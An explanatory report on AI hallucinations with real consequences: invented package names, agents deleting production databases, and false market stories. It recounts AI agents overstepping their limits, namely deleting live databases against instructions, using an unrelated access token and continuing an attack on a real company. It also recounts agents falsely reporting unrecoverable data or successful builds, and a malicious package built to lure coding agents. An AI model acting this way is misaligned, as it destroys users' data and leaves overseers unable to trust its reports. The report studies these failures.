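Churilov also exposed his list of shared names online in April 2026, a day after reporting it privately, which created an accidental experiment. Names on the list were no more likely to be registered than the others. This is only mildly reassuring, because the study was too small to detect any increase in the registration rate smaller than a jump from about 1% to 10%.

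Older malware may be the more immediate concern. The models were still suggesting at least 23 package names that had hosted malicious code before the registries removed it.

### The risk over twenty mentions

A rate of 4% sounds low, but a project may mention many packages. If each mention has the same probability p of being invented, and the mentions are independent, the chance that all 20 are real is (1 − p)²⁰. The chance of at least one invention is therefore:

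1 − (1 − p)²⁰

With Claude Haiku 4.5's rate of 3.63%, this comes to 52%. With GPT-5.4-mini's 5.02%, it is 64%.

Real mentions are unlikely to be independent, because a model that gets a package name wrong once will often get it wrong again, especially within the same project. Haiku's 1,098 invented mentions involved only 605 different names. This clustering leaves some projects with several invented names and more projects with none, so the true chance of finding at least one is lower than the formula gives.

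The rate also varies from project to project. Claude Sonnet 4.6 invented 5.13% of the Python package names it mentioned, but only 1.67% of the JavaScript ones. Over 20 mentions, the same formula gives a 65% chance of at least one invented name for Python and 29% for JavaScript. A developer using only well-known packages should face a lower risk than either figure, and one using obscure packages may face a higher one.

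For most projects, 52–64% is probably too high. The chance of installing malware is far lower still, because most invented names still lead only to an error message.

### Why an existence check is not enough

Checking that a package exists before installing it, as is usually advised, catches only names that nobody has registered, and those are harmless. The check would have caught react-codeshift on 13 January 2026 but not two days later, by which time someone had registered the name.

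An invented name can also belong to an unrelated project. In September 2026, Schipper looked up four names that researchers had given as examples of invented packages. All four were on PyPI, but none was the package a developer would likely want.

| Name | What PyPI had under that name | What the developer probably wanted |
|---|---|---|
| tabula | A tool for formatting text tables, last updated in 2012 | tabula-py, which extracts tables from PDFs |
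| haystack | A tool for searching a program's memory, last updated in 2017 | haystack-ai, for building LLM applications |
| faiss | A single release from 2019 | faiss-cpu |
| pil | A long-dormant package | pillow |

The check can also raise false alarms. Some names under Ember's prefix are valid in code but have no separate npm package, because they come as part of a larger one. A tool that flags every name missing from npm would flag correct Ember code, and developers who see too many false alarms may start ignoring the tool.

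A package can be malicious even if no model invented its name. ReversingLabs describes a case in which an AI agent added a malicious package to a project, exposing credentials that gave attackers access to the user's cryptocurrency wallets. An existence check would have approved the package because it was real. The attackers had designed it to attract coding agents, so this was a case of deception rather than a known hallucination.

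### What two-layer detectors achieve

Some newer tools also check whether packages that exist look genuine. *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) presents one for small models that developers run on their own machines. It looks up each name on PyPI and, if the package exists, uses a classifier to assess whether it looks genuine, based on features such as the number of maintainers and whether it links to a GitHub page. When the detector flags a name, the model tries again, and after repeated failures a larger model takes over.

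A test of the system used 300 requests, many of them designed to provoke invented names. The small model's first answer passed the detector in 62% of cases, and 76% passed after the retries and the larger model's attempts. The larger model fixed only 14 of the 85 failures it received. Both models belonged to Meta's Llama family and often invented the same names, so using a closely related model to check another's work is a weak safeguard.

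About half of the 179 flags were for packages already on PyPI, so Raj and Sahu conclude that an existence check alone would miss half of the problem. That is probably an overestimate, because their tool collected names from ordinary code as well as from install commands. "PIL" is the correct name in code that uses pillow, and tabula, faiss, haystack and two others on their list are also correct in code. These six names account for 54 of the 90 flags on existing packages. Many of the 54 may be false alarms about working code, although the same names would be mistakes in an install command.

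A simple rule, which flagged a package only if it had neither a listed maintainer nor a GitHub link, did as well as the classifier or slightly better. Both can mistake a genuine package that is only a few days old for a suspicious one, and an attacker can fool either by filling in the missing details. Raj and Sahu did not test the system against anyone trying to fool it.

Hillah and colleagues are more cautious and estimate the probability that each package is a problem instead of giving a yes-or-no verdict. Across 1,734 pieces of Python code, their second layer of checks raised ten flags that an existence check had missed, all for the same two packages. It put the chance of a problem at only about 30%, and the researchers stress that both packages may be legitimate new projects. A score that low is a good reason for a person to review a package, but not to block it automatically.

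Other defences work before the name reaches the developer. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses*, letting models look up package information before answering cut the Python hallucination rate from 24.7% to 11.5%, but several techniques that change how a model picks its next word raised the rate. *PackMonitor* (2026) blocks nonexistent names as the model writes them. This should eliminate names missing from its list of real packages, but the list can include an attacker's package, and a model blocked from using one name may suggest a real package that does the wrong job.

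Durnas recommends checking who published a package and when, and restricting agents' permission to install software without approval. For react-codeshift, this check would have shown that the package was days old and that its publisher had no connection to React. Developers can also block setup scripts to stop malware that runs during installation. Blocking them would not have stopped the packages that OpenSourceMalware found, because their code ran only when a program loaded them.

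The simplest way to check the package name for a well-known tool is to copy the install command from the project's own website. Hugging Face's command installs huggingface_hub, so anyone who copied it would have avoided Lanyado's package, whether the wrong name came from a chatbot, a forum or a guess.

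## What happened when AI agents and engineers acted on false facts in live systems?

A mistake about a company's live systems can do damage at once, whereas an invented package name is harmless until somebody registers it. The database or website already exists, and the agent, or the engineer it advises, often has permission to change it. Engineers call the systems that customers use "production" and try out changes on separate copies, known as test or staging environments.

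False information can cause damage in live systems or hide damage already done. At PocketOS, a small software company, an agent deleted the live database, apparently because it misunderstood what a command would do. At Meta and Amazon, people followed an agent's bad advice. At Replit, which sells an AI coding tool, an agent deleted a customer's database and then wrongly told him that he could not recover the data.

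### Agents that were wrong about what they were changing

PocketOS makes reservation, payment and vehicle-tracking software for car rental companies. On 24 April 2026, a Cursor agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 deleted PocketOS's production database in about nine seconds. The agent was working in the staging environment when it ran into a mismatched credential, according to securityv0 (2026). It searched the code, found an unrelated access token for PocketOS's hosting company, Railway, and used it to delete the storage volume that held the live data.

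Jer Crane, the founder, asked the agent to explain itself. Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) reprints the reply, in which the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion "would be scoped to staging only" and had not checked. If that is accurate, a made-up fact about the volume caused the deletion. The deletion is well documented, but a hallucination is only a plausible cause, because the agent wrote this afterwards, in answer to an accusation, and a model can produce a convincing explanation whether or not it matches what happened. A log showing that the agent had stated the assumption before it ran the command would be much better evidence. Business Today also reports that the agent misread an instruction to "clean up unused resources", whereas the agent wrote that nobody had asked it to delete anything.

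It is clearer what allowed this to happen. *'No warning, no confirmation'* in The Indian Express reports that the token had no limits on what it could do and that nothing in the process asked for confirmation. The agent's instructions did forbid destructive commands that the user had not requested, but Crane called such instructions "advisory, not enforcing".

OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports a 30-hour outage. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* says some rental companies could not find the records of customers who had arrived to collect their cars. Three months of reservations disappeared, but PocketOS recovered its data two days later, according to Geo News' *AI agent goes rogue, deletes entire production database of company*. The Indian Express describes a partial recovery with significant gaps,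 which may reflect an earlier stage of the recovery.

Crane reported that the same command had deleted the backups. But according to securityv0's summary, Railway said that an old deletion route had made the backups unavailable in the customer's control panel, while separate offsite copies survived. If Railway's account is accurate, reports that the agent destroyed every backup are wrong.

Similar deletions followed in July. Bruno Lemos, a software engineer, asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to create sample data for testing on his own machine. The agent ran the project's tests and then a cleanup command that emptied the live database's users table, according to the AI Incident Database. The address labelled as the test database led to the live one. OpenAI later acknowledged reports of unauthorised deletions and said it was adding safeguards. Antipov (2026) reported in *«База данных уничтожена.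 Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* that in the same month Claude Opus 5 mistook another developer's live environment for the test one, and that backups saved only part of the data.

Lemos's agent acted on false information in the project's own settings, which identified the live database as the test one. This was a configuration error rather than a hallucination. The PocketOS agent's guess, if it made one, had no source.

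Agents can also invent the address of a whole software project. If a user asks a coding assistant to "clone librepods", meaning to copy that project from GitHub, the assistant has to supply the name of the account that owns it. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026) reports that models invented the wrong owner for 92% of the recent, trending GitHub projects tested. Some of the invented addresses were free for anyone to register, and production coding assistants ran copy commands that contained such errors. The react-codeshift case involved the same problem with a single package. The error rate is probably lower for older, well-known projects, whose owners' names appear more often in training data.

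Fewer people may now have a chance to notice such an error before it reaches the public. Vercel, which hosts websites and applications, announced that coding agents trigger more than half of its deployments (the step that puts a new version online), up from less than 3% six months earlier.

An agent can also continue acting after it corrects a false belief. According to the AI Incident Database, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web domain matched a fictional target's during an Anthropic security test, and continued after recognising that the company was probably real.

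### Engineers who followed an agent's advice

In March 2026 a Meta employee posted a technical question on an internal forum. A software engineer used an in-house AI agent to analyse it, and the agent posted an answer without the engineer's approval, according to The Information, which saw the incident report. An employee then followed the answer. This exposed large amounts of company and user data to unauthorised engineers for more than two hours, as ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* describes. Meta rated the incident "Sev 1", its second-highest severity level.

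The Information called the agent "rogue", a word that fits its unapproved post better than the exposure, which happened only after a person with access to the systems acted on the post. An approval step would have helped only if the first engineer had noticed the mistake, and that engineer had turned to the agent because the question needed analysis.

Knowles (2026) reports in *Meta AI agent exposes sensitive data in internal leak* that Meta confirmed the agent had given faulty guidance. But Meta has not published the guidance, so outsiders can't tell whether the agent invented something, such as a setting that did not exist, or recommended a real change and missed its side effects. Only the first would be a hallucination, so a hallucination is plausible but unconfirmed. Meta also said that "no user data was mishandled" and that none of it leaked outside the company. Both statements could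 be true even though employees could see data they should not have.

In early March 2026, Amazon's retail website had four severe incidents within a week, one of which left shoppers unable to check out or see account information and prices for six hours. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop as its retail website* (Roytburg, 2026) summarises the Financial Times's findings about a document prepared for an internal meeting. The first version listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025, but someone removed that line before the meeting.

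Amazon responded that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved AI tools. In that incident, an engineer had followed "inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki". Amazon also said the Financial Times had corrected some of its initial claims.

Amazon did not identify the incident and said only that the outages varied in impact and duration, so it may have been the six-hour outage or a much smaller one. Amazon's statement therefore does not support the link in Roytburg's headline, which attributes the website's crashes to the wiki advice. It also does not support the link in Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*, which lists lost orders and lost revenue as the result straight after describing the advice.

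Amazon also calls the cause "unrelated to AI", which is odd because its statement describes the user as following an AI tool's wrong advice. It blames its systems for letting a "user error" have a wider impact than it should have. Both the advice and the weak limits on its impact can be causes, and Amazon chose to name the one it could fix in its own systems.

Amazon said it had fixed the issue and updated its internal guidance. Roytburg quotes an internal note, obtained by CNBC, from Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for the shopping site's infrastructure. Treadwell admitted that safeguards for generative AI were not yet fully established and planned "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site. Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers working with AI, which is compatible with Treadwell's note if the friction took some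 other form.

If the tool accurately repeated the wiki page's advice, this was not strictly a hallucination, because the answer matched its source, which was out of date. Amazon's word "inferred" leaves some doubt, since the tool may have drawn a conclusion that the page did not justify even when it was new. Comparing the answer with the page would settle this, but both are internal.

Checking that the wiki page existed would not have caught the error, and checking that it contained the advice might only have confirmed that it did. The engineer would have needed to know that the system had changed since someone wrote the page. A person reading the wiki directly might notice an old date or the name of a team that no longer exists, but an AI summary can easily leave out those clues.

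Public records contain fewer cases of people following bad AI output than of agents acting directly. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 events involving AI agents. The agent acted in 380 of them, and a person acted on AI output in 36. Real consequences followed in 31 of those 36 cases (86%), compared with 33% of the cases where the agent acted.

Those percentages do not show that following advice is more dangerous. Researchers publish many demonstrations of how an attacker could misuse an agent, and these count as agents acting even though nobody was harmed, but an engineer's bad decision usually becomes public only if it causes trouble. "Real consequences" is also a broad category, since one of the 31 appears to be the huggingface-cli test, whose package was empty. Kumar and colleagues warn that their catalogue cannot measure how often agents fail,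 and they disclose that their employer sells security products for agents.

### Replit's false report

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software business SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a code freeze, a period when nobody may change the software, and had repeatedly told the agent to do nothing without permission. The agent deleted his production database anyway. It later wrote that it had "panicked" and called the deletion a "catastrophic failure of judgment" (SFist, 2025). As with PocketOS, such messages are poor evidence of why the agent acted.

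Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data while working in development, and called this "unacceptable". The deletion is an admitted case of harm by an AI agent, but not a confirmed hallucination, because no log or admission shows a particular false belief that led to it.

The clearest hallucination came afterwards, when the agent told Lemkin that a rollback, which restores an earlier version of the data, would not work. Fortune (2025) reported that he recovered the data anyway and suspected that the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the recovery options. The engineer and blogger Vanlightly likewise writes that Lemkin ignored the agent's advice, tried the rollback and got his data back.

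Masad said that Replit had backups and described restoring them as "one-click", according to California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*. Yet the same article repeats the agent's false claim, describing Lemkin as having "no ability to roll back the changes".

If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have abandoned data that was still there or started rebuilding the database by hand. A false report can make a temporary loss permanent. In this case, he probably lost some time and worried a good deal.

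The agent also created 4,000 fictional users, according to the AI Incident Database's *AI coding tool wipes production database, fabricates 4,000 users* (2025), a copy of a Cybernews article. The headline presents this as part of a cover-up, but nobody has shown that the agent intended one. Coding agents often create sample records so that an application has something to display. Fake records can still mislead an owner, who may see a full table and assume the real data is safe.

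Masad offered Lemkin a refund and announced three changes: automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollback, and a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. The first and third would help prevent another deletion, but none would stop the agent from giving a wrong answer about whether a user can recover lost data.

Developers often get less dramatic false reports from their agents. Christopher Meiklejohn, who keeps a database of his agent's notable failures, logged 22 in one week and 34 in the next. Meiklejohn (2026) writes in *Babysitting the Agent* that the most common failure in both weeks was the agent claiming something worked when he found that it did not. His log covers only his own projects, but Claude Code also misreported its results in ScarfBench, an IBM test that asked coding agents to move whole applications from one Java framework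 to another. According to ZURB, a design company, it reported that 29 of 30 applications had built successfully. Only 22 had, including the one it had marked as a failure, so it was wrong about 9 of the 30.

One possible cause is that some commands never finish. An agent may send several commands at once, and if one fails, the software running the agent may cancel the others, leaving some results empty. A page by the independent developer yurukusa (2026) describes how Claude Opus 4.8 sometimes filled in the missing results with the output it expected, such as a tick and the word "done", so the user saw what looked like a record of a successful command.

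Agents can also report trouble that never happened. In *When Your AI Pair Programmer Starts Making Sh*t Up*, therealjhuber describes Claude adding a security warning to its summary of a code change. Claude warned that malicious instructions had appeared when it read a project file, although the file itself was clean and nothing had run. There had been no such attack, but a security team that trusted the warning could have wasted hours looking for an intruder.

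### Were these ordinary permission failures?

People made mistakes like these long before AI agents existed. An engineer can type a command into the wrong window, follow a colleague's bad advice or trust an old wiki page. If an agent's access lets it do damage, a person with the same access could do that damage too.

*The deployment succeeded, but I deployed the wrong agent* (El Bruno, 2026) describes a harmless example. El Bruno put a sample AI agent online, and every automatic check passed. When he asked the agent who it was, it said it was ChatGPT, although his code told it to give a different name. He first suspected leftover files from an earlier build, and took a morning to work out that he had deployed the wrong version of the code. His false belief about the running system did not come from a model.

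Sometimes people cause incidents that are first blamed on AI. Tom's Hardware reported the loss of a finished season of a Swedish television show in *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*. The broadcaster investigated and blamed human error, according to Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*.

Wang and colleagues also tested the causes of such incidents by experiment. They rebuilt reported incidents offline in two versions that differed only in the hazard the report had blamed. For each model M, the effect of the hazard is:

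τ_M = Pr[h | do(H)] − Pr[h | do(¬H)]

Here h is the harm, H is the hazard and ¬H is its absence. The "do" means the experimenters added or removed the hazard themselves. If τ_M is above zero, the hazard makes the harm more likely.

To reconstruct the Replit incident, the researchers asked models to fix a bug in a demonstration application during a code freeze. In one version the project's tests used the production database, and in the other they used a temporary one. Current models wiped live data in about half the sessions where tests used the production database and in none of the 15 sessions where they used a temporary one. With only 15 sessions, the true rate for the temporary database could still be up to about 20%, but the difference between the two versions is large. The researchers could not see Replit's logs, so their reconstruction may differ from what Lemkin's agent did.

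The pattern held across 108 reconstructions of 96 incidents. Five models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of sessions when the hazard was present, and in at most 1% when it was removed. Attackers played no part in 62 of the 72 incidents that had done real-world harm. In those 62, the agents did what their task required but missed an ordinary danger, such as a shared database. Removing one hazard prevented nearly all the harm, which strongly supports blaming how people set up the systems.

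In another part of the experiment, the researchers left the hazard in place but added a warning after each result the agent received. The warning stated the danger and its consequence, for example that the tests would erase the production database. Harm fell for all five models, and to 2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. With a note of the same length that did not mention the danger, the harm rate stayed between 83% and 98%. These rates are far above the overall 18% to 33%, presumably because the researchers tried the warnings on sessions that usually went wrong.

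The agents had the same access with either note, so failing to recognise the danger was also a cause. Most of the harm remained when the researchers only repeated a rule, and when they stated the fact without its consequence. The result for repeated rules fits Lemkin's experience of giving the same order again and again. Overlooking a danger is different from inventing a fact, and in some sessions the agent had never seen the hazard, so the experiment is better evidence about missed dangers than about hallucination. It also had no human participants, so it can't show whether engineers would have avoided the same mistakes.

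The permission argument is largely right for the deletions at PocketOS and Replit. A token restricted to staging, or a separate development database, would have protected the live data even if the agent acted on false information. The argument is less convincing for Meta and Amazon, where employees were using access they presumably needed for their work. Tighter limits might have reduced the damage, but the advice would still have been wrong, and the next person to ask might have received it too.

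The argument does not cover Replit's false report, because no restriction on the agent's access would have made its answer about the rollback true. A human colleague could also have wrongly told Lemkin that the data was gone, but Lemkin could then have asked whether the colleague had tried to restore it and expected an answer based on memory. An agent may invent its answer to that question too. Lemkin found out that the agent's answer was false by trying the rollback himself.

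## Has anyone traded on hallucinated content?

No fund, bank or broker has publicly confirmed making a trade because of a hallucination. However, traders may have only seconds to check an AI's answer, whereas Lemkin had time to test the agent's answer before relying on it. A completed trade is also hard to undo because it involves another party.

Several incidents come close, and news reports tend to lump them together as AI fooling the markets. They are evidence for three different claims:

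- A trader or program acted on an invention.
- An invention moved a price.
- A price moved because someone exposed an invention.

Proving the first requires evidence about a decision, such as an order log or the research note behind an order. Proving the second requires price data and ruling out other news. The third doesn't require anyone to be deceived, because investors who sell after a model's mistake becomes public are acting on accurate information.

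### Programs that acted on a wrong number

Lobstar Wilde was an AI agent with a social media account, a cryptocurrency wallet and permission to spend what was in it. Strangers created a token in its name and gave it 5% of the supply. In February 2026 the agent gave its entire holding, about 52 million tokens, to someone who had asked for roughly $320 to treat an uncle's tetanus.

The agent's owner, pashpashpash, explained the mistake in a blog post, *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*. The agent's session had crashed because the name of a tool call exceeded a 200-character limit, so he started a new one and told the agent to catch up by reading its old conversations. It relearned its habit of buying tokens for people who begged, but not that it already owned millions of those tokens. It bought about $300 worth, checked its balance only afterwards, mistook the whole balance for the new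 purchase and sent it all.

Finance Magnates' *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet* gives a different explanation, that the bot meant to send 52,439 tokens but sent about 52,439,000. The owner's version is more convincing because the agent sent everything it had, and a misplaced decimal point would have matched its full balance only by coincidence.

The loss was also smaller than the blog post's title suggests. Finance Magnates values the tokens at roughly $250,000 and reports that the recipient could sell them for only about $40,000 because there were few buyers.

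This incident belongs under the first claim because a program acted on something false. The balance was correct, but the agent was wrong about where the tokens had come from. That error counts as a hallucination if the agent stated it as fact, but the owner quotes no log in which it did, so a hallucination is only plausible. The transfer was also not a trade. The only trade involved, the $300 purchase, went as intended.

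Moonwell, a lending service that runs as code on several blockchains, had a larger loss in the same month, and hallucination had less to do with it. Borrowers put up cryptocurrency as collateral, and a price feed called an oracle supplies its value. If the value falls too low, anyone can pay off part of the loan in exchange for collateral, which is called liquidation.

One form of collateral was cbETH, a token from the exchange Coinbase that was worth about 1.12 ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain. To get its price in dollars, the code should have multiplied two numbers:

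dollar price of cbETH = (ether per cbETH) × (dollars per ether)

The new code left out the second number. It therefore valued a token worth about $2,200 at $1.12, according to Moonwell's incident report, quoted in Protos' *DeFi, meet Claude*. Liquidators took 1,096 cbETH, leaving Moonwell with $1.78 million in loans that the remaining collateral could not cover. Its staff limited new borrowing, but correcting the oracle required a five-day process of voting and waiting, so the liquidations continued.

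A Moonwell contributor wrote the faulty change with Claude Opus 4.6, which is listed as co-author in the record of the change. OECD's *AI-Generated Code Error Causes $1.78M Loss in DeFi Protocol Moonwell* (2026) therefore lists the loss as an AI incident. But leaving out a multiplication is an ordinary bug. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell lending protocol suffers $1.78 million loss after second oracle misconfiguration* reports that the security auditor who first blamed Claude later softened his criticism, noting that even senior developers could have made the same mistake. Mikko Ohtamaa of Trading Strategy, quoted by Protos, said the project had no test for whether a price was sensible. Two other oracle problems had left Moonwell with $5.4 million in bad debt the previous autumn. Protos attributes those problems to gaps between price feeds and to a hack elsewhere.

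Moonwell's code acted on a false price, but that price came from a faulty formula, not a model's claim. The case would be closer to trading on hallucinated content if Claude had told the developer that the feed was already in dollars. The traders weren't fooled. According to Web3 Is Going Just Great, bots and people rushed to take advantage of the wrong price.

### False stories that may have moved a price

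The closest case to a hallucination moving a share price involves Roadzen, which sells AI technology for car insurance. The Motley Fool, an investment website, published an AI-generated article that wrongly said Roadzen's quarterly revenue had missed analysts' forecasts by more than 50%. Quartz's *This insurance company's stock tumbled after an AI-generated article reported inaccurate data* reports that other outlets shared the article and Roadzen's stock fell 10.2%. A miss that large would be a good reason to sell, so the article plausibly had an effect.

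The model plausibly hallucinated the forecast, and this plausibly affected the price, but neither is certain. The model may have copied a wrong forecast from a data feed instead of inventing one. Roadzen had also published its results the same day, and investors may have disliked the real figures.

An earlier, similar case in China has more price data. On 24 May 2023, shares in iFlytek, a speech-recognition company, fell more than 9% during the day and closed down 4.26%, as a screenshot circulated of an article claiming that the company had violated users' privacy. Caixin's *Iflytek Stock Plunges After Chatbot Cries Foul* (2023) reports that a chatbot wrote the article in response to the prompt "write a warning of major risks for Iflytek". A prompt like that can lead a model to describe a scandal even when there isn't one.

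Small investors and iFlytek both blamed the article for the fall, according to South China Morning Post's *Chinese artificial intelligence firm iFlytek blames chatbot-generated article*. The tool's logo in the screenshot closely resembled that of Ernie Bot, made by iFlytek's competitor Baidu, and OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Article Causes iFlytek Stock Crash and Sparks Legal Dispute* (2023) records a public dispute between the two companies. The article's AI origin is inferred from the screenshot, since no chatbot maker is known to have confirmed it.

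The share price only partly supports iFlytek's explanation. A false story that investors soon saw through would explain a sharp drop and a partial recovery on the same day. But the South China Morning Post's figures imply that the shares fell about another 1.7% on Thursday, after the company had denied the claims. On Friday they closed about 4% below their level before the article. A false story can't easily explain a loss that lasted after it was corrected. The shares had risen more than 70% since January, so some investors may have been taking profits.

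Prices can also fall in response to a text that nobody presents as true. In February 2026, a 7,000-word memo went viral that described a hypothetical future in which companies rush to replace workers with AI. Axios' *AI "hot takes" are becoming a market risk* (2026) reports that shares in companies the memo mentioned, including Uber and Mastercard, fell by 4% or more. The memo was openly speculative, so it was not a hallucination, even if an AI wrote it. But it shows that a price can drop after a false article even if few sellers believe it, because some may sell in the expectation that others will.

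### Ten minutes in April 2025

The best-documented case of a false claim moving prices involves no known use of AI. On 7 April 2025, after US shares had already fallen over President Trump's new tariffs, a headline spread that he was considering a 90-day pause for every country except China. It apparently came from one person's misreading of an interview with Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, according to Axios' *Markets lurch on false Trump tariff pause report* (2025). NPR's *How a false X post about pausing tariffs* (2025) gives a timeline.

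| Eastern Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 8:30 | Hassett, asked on Fox News about a pause, says the president will decide |
| 10:08 | Start of the ten minutes in which Dow Jones measured a $2.4 trillion swing |
| About 10:11 | First known post of the false headline, by an X account with about 1,100 followers |
| About 10:12 | Cheers on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange |
| About 10:13 | An account with more than 850,000 followers repeats the headline |
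| 10:18 | End of the ten minutes |

CNBC then put the claim in an on-screen banner, and Reuters published it based on that banner. The White House denied it and prices fell back. CNBC corrected its first report within about 20 minutes, according to PolitiFact, which was quick for a newsroom but too late for anyone who had bought at the peak.

The measured swing began three minutes before the first known post. Prices may already have been rising for another reason, or the rumour may have reached traders earlier. The person behind the first account told reporters that the rumour had come from "trading desks", but would not elaborate. So even in this case, where every post was timed, it is hard to say how much of the movement the false headline caused.

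Traders could have checked the headline against Hassett's interview, which had been public for more than an hour and a half. But they would have missed the rise if they had stopped to watch it, and they could profit even from a false headline by buying immediately and selling before the denial.

Some coverage has since linked the episode to AI. Market Realist's *Turns out, an AI-generated fake news has the power* (2026) uses it as the main example but acknowledges in the text that AI was not involved.

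An AI tool could make the same kind of mistake, and one at the financial news service Bloomberg already had. On 26 March 2025, twelve days before the false headline, Bloomberg published a story about car tariffs with an AI-written summary that gave the wrong timing for a broader round of tariffs. Bloomberg had corrected at least three dozen AI summaries that year, according to a New York Times count cited by Roush (2025) in *Bloomberg has a rocky start with AI summaries*. Another summary contained the false claim that a union opposed a steel mill owner's plans, according to The Washington Times (2025). Bloomberg replied that 99% of its AI summaries met its standards and that journalists could remove any that did not.

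Many of Bloomberg's readers trade for a living, so a wrong tariff date could easily reach someone about to place an order, but nobody is known to have traded on it. *Google's AI falsely declares Japanese company bankrupt* describes an error from July 2026, when a Google search summary wrongly listed Iwate Sen'i, a Japanese textile wholesaler with about 90 employees, as closed and in liquidation. Nobody is known to have traded on that error either. For a company of that size, the greater danger may be that a supplier or lender reads the summary and stops giving the company credit.

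### The soda ash articles

In August 2026 a Chinese regulator penalised a man who had published false AI-written stories about a company while trading on the price of its product. This case most clearly connects AI text to a trader's profit, but the falsehoods were probably deliberate.

The product was soda ash, a raw material for glass. The investor, who was born in 1997 and lives in Chengdu, ran an account on a Baidu publishing platform. On 28 November 2023 he posted four similar articles saying a boiler failure had stopped a producer in Inner Mongolia and would take at least six months to repair. Two days later he posted 13 more, saying an earthquake had damaged the company's factory. Based on the times given in Deep News' *Individual Born in 1997 Fined Nearly 500,000 Yuan for Using AI*, he posted the second batch at a rate of about one article every three and a half minutes.

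He had used AI to write all 17 from unverified rumours online. They got about 8,800 views by the day after each batch. Some investors asked the company whether the stories were true, and others reported him to the authorities. Meanwhile, he traded soda ash futures (contracts to buy or sell soda ash at a set price on a later date) and made 85,028.85 yuan after fees. The Sichuan Securities Regulatory Bureau confiscated that sum and fined him 400,000 yuan.

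He argued that the articles had done no harm, that he was not at fault and that his profits had nothing to do with them. The bureau rejected all three arguments, according to 金融界's *警惕AI金融“小作文”！“95后”投资者造谣套利遭重罚* (2026). It found that he had shown clear intent by publishing the stories without checking them, and it counted everything he earned from futures during that period as illegal gains. The 85,000 yuan therefore doesn't show that any trader acted on the articles or that they moved the price of soda ash.

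Blaming the AI doesn't work as a defence either. Bai Yaohua, a lawyer quoted in the same article, said that regulators look at a person's intent and what he published, not the technology he used. In a similar case in May 2026, one of two people who had spread a false story about a listed company's chip orders argued that AI had generated the content and that there was no malice. The Beijing regulator still fined that person 250,000 yuan, although the person had made only 173.70 yuan.

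The soda ash case belongs under the second claim because it looks like an attempt to move a price, though there is no proof that it succeeded. The formal charge was fabricating and spreading false information, not market manipulation, but the conduct is closer to manipulation than to an accident. In an accidental case, someone believes something a model made up and acts on it. This investor could profit from the stories without believing them, as long as other traders did. He may have believed the original rumours, and the model may have added details. But someone who thought the factory was damaged would have had a reason to buy futures, and no obvious reason to publish 13 versions of the news in 42 minutes.

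The penalty came during a wider crackdown by Chinese regulators. Reuters' *China to crack down on stock market fake news* reported in March 2025 that they planned to work with the police against people who spread false market news, and that state media said AI was making such news easier to spread. Cases like these are likely to dominate the public record, because regulators can investigate a published article and a trading account but would find much less evidence if a fund privately traded on its own false information.

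### Alphabet's fall after Bard's mistake

Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost $100 billion in market value in a single day in February 2023, after its new chatbot Bard got a fact wrong in an advertisement. Bard was asked what discoveries by the James Webb Space Telescope would interest a nine-year-old, and one of its answers was that the telescope had taken the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. The European Southern Observatory's Very Large Telescope actually took the first ones in 2004, as RTÉ's *Alphabet shares dive after Google AI chatbot Bard gets answer wrong* explains.

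Investors were reacting to the news that Google's answer to ChatGPT made mistakes, which was true and relevant to the company's future. They did not trade on the false claim itself, which was about telescopes and had nothing to do with Alphabet's finances. The case therefore belongs under the third claim. The customers who left Cursor in disgust at an unlabelled bot were similarly reacting to something true.

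Even the third claim is uncertain here, because investors had other reasons to sell that day. Google held a presentation but did not say how or when it would build Bard into its main search engine. Microsoft had shown a version of Bing with ChatGPT's technology a day earlier, and it was already available to the public. Reuters pointed out the telescope error shortly before Google's presentation began, so the two pieces of bad news arrived almost together. Minute-by-minute prices might partly separate their effects, but the $100 billion figure covers the whole day, and attributing all of it to one hallucination greatly overstates the error's effect.

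### Why firms would rarely disclose such a trade

Man Group, a large investment firm, already uses a system called AlphaGPT to draft the reasoning for possible trades and look for anomalies in unusual data sources, according to McCombs School of Business' *Keeping Humans in the Loop*. An invented figure in such a draft could influence an order if nobody caught it.

Some models also trade directly. Finance Magnates' *Getting to Know your (AI) Agent* reports that in recent public contests with real money, most models lost money, traded too often and made very different decisions when given the same instructions. Those losses are poor evidence of hallucination, because a model can read every figure correctly and still pick bad trades.

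The US Financial Industry Regulatory Authority's report for 2026 was its first to include a section on generative AI. The regulator told brokerages to develop procedures for hallucinations and to watch for agents acting "beyond the user's actual or intended scope and authority", according to Fortune (2026). This warning is about what could happen and doesn't identify a trade made on hallucinated content.

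If a fund traded on an invented figure, outsiders would probably never hear of it. A fund has to report its losses to clients, but it seldom explains the research behind a single position, which it may regard as a trade secret. HHS's opponents could look up its footnotes because it had to publish them, whereas a fund's research notes stay inside the firm. Admitting that a model had made up a number would also lead clients to ask about every other trade that used the same tool, and might prompt a lawsuit or a regulatory inquiry.

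Even the fund may not know whether it has traded on hallucinated content. Once an analyst has copied a figure from a chatbot into a spreadsheet, it looks like any other figure. A losing trade may not expose the error, because losses have many possible explanations and markets often go against sound research. If the trade makes money, the fund has little reason to check the numbers. An invented forecast can be right about the direction of a price by luck, so some of these trades have probably been profitable.

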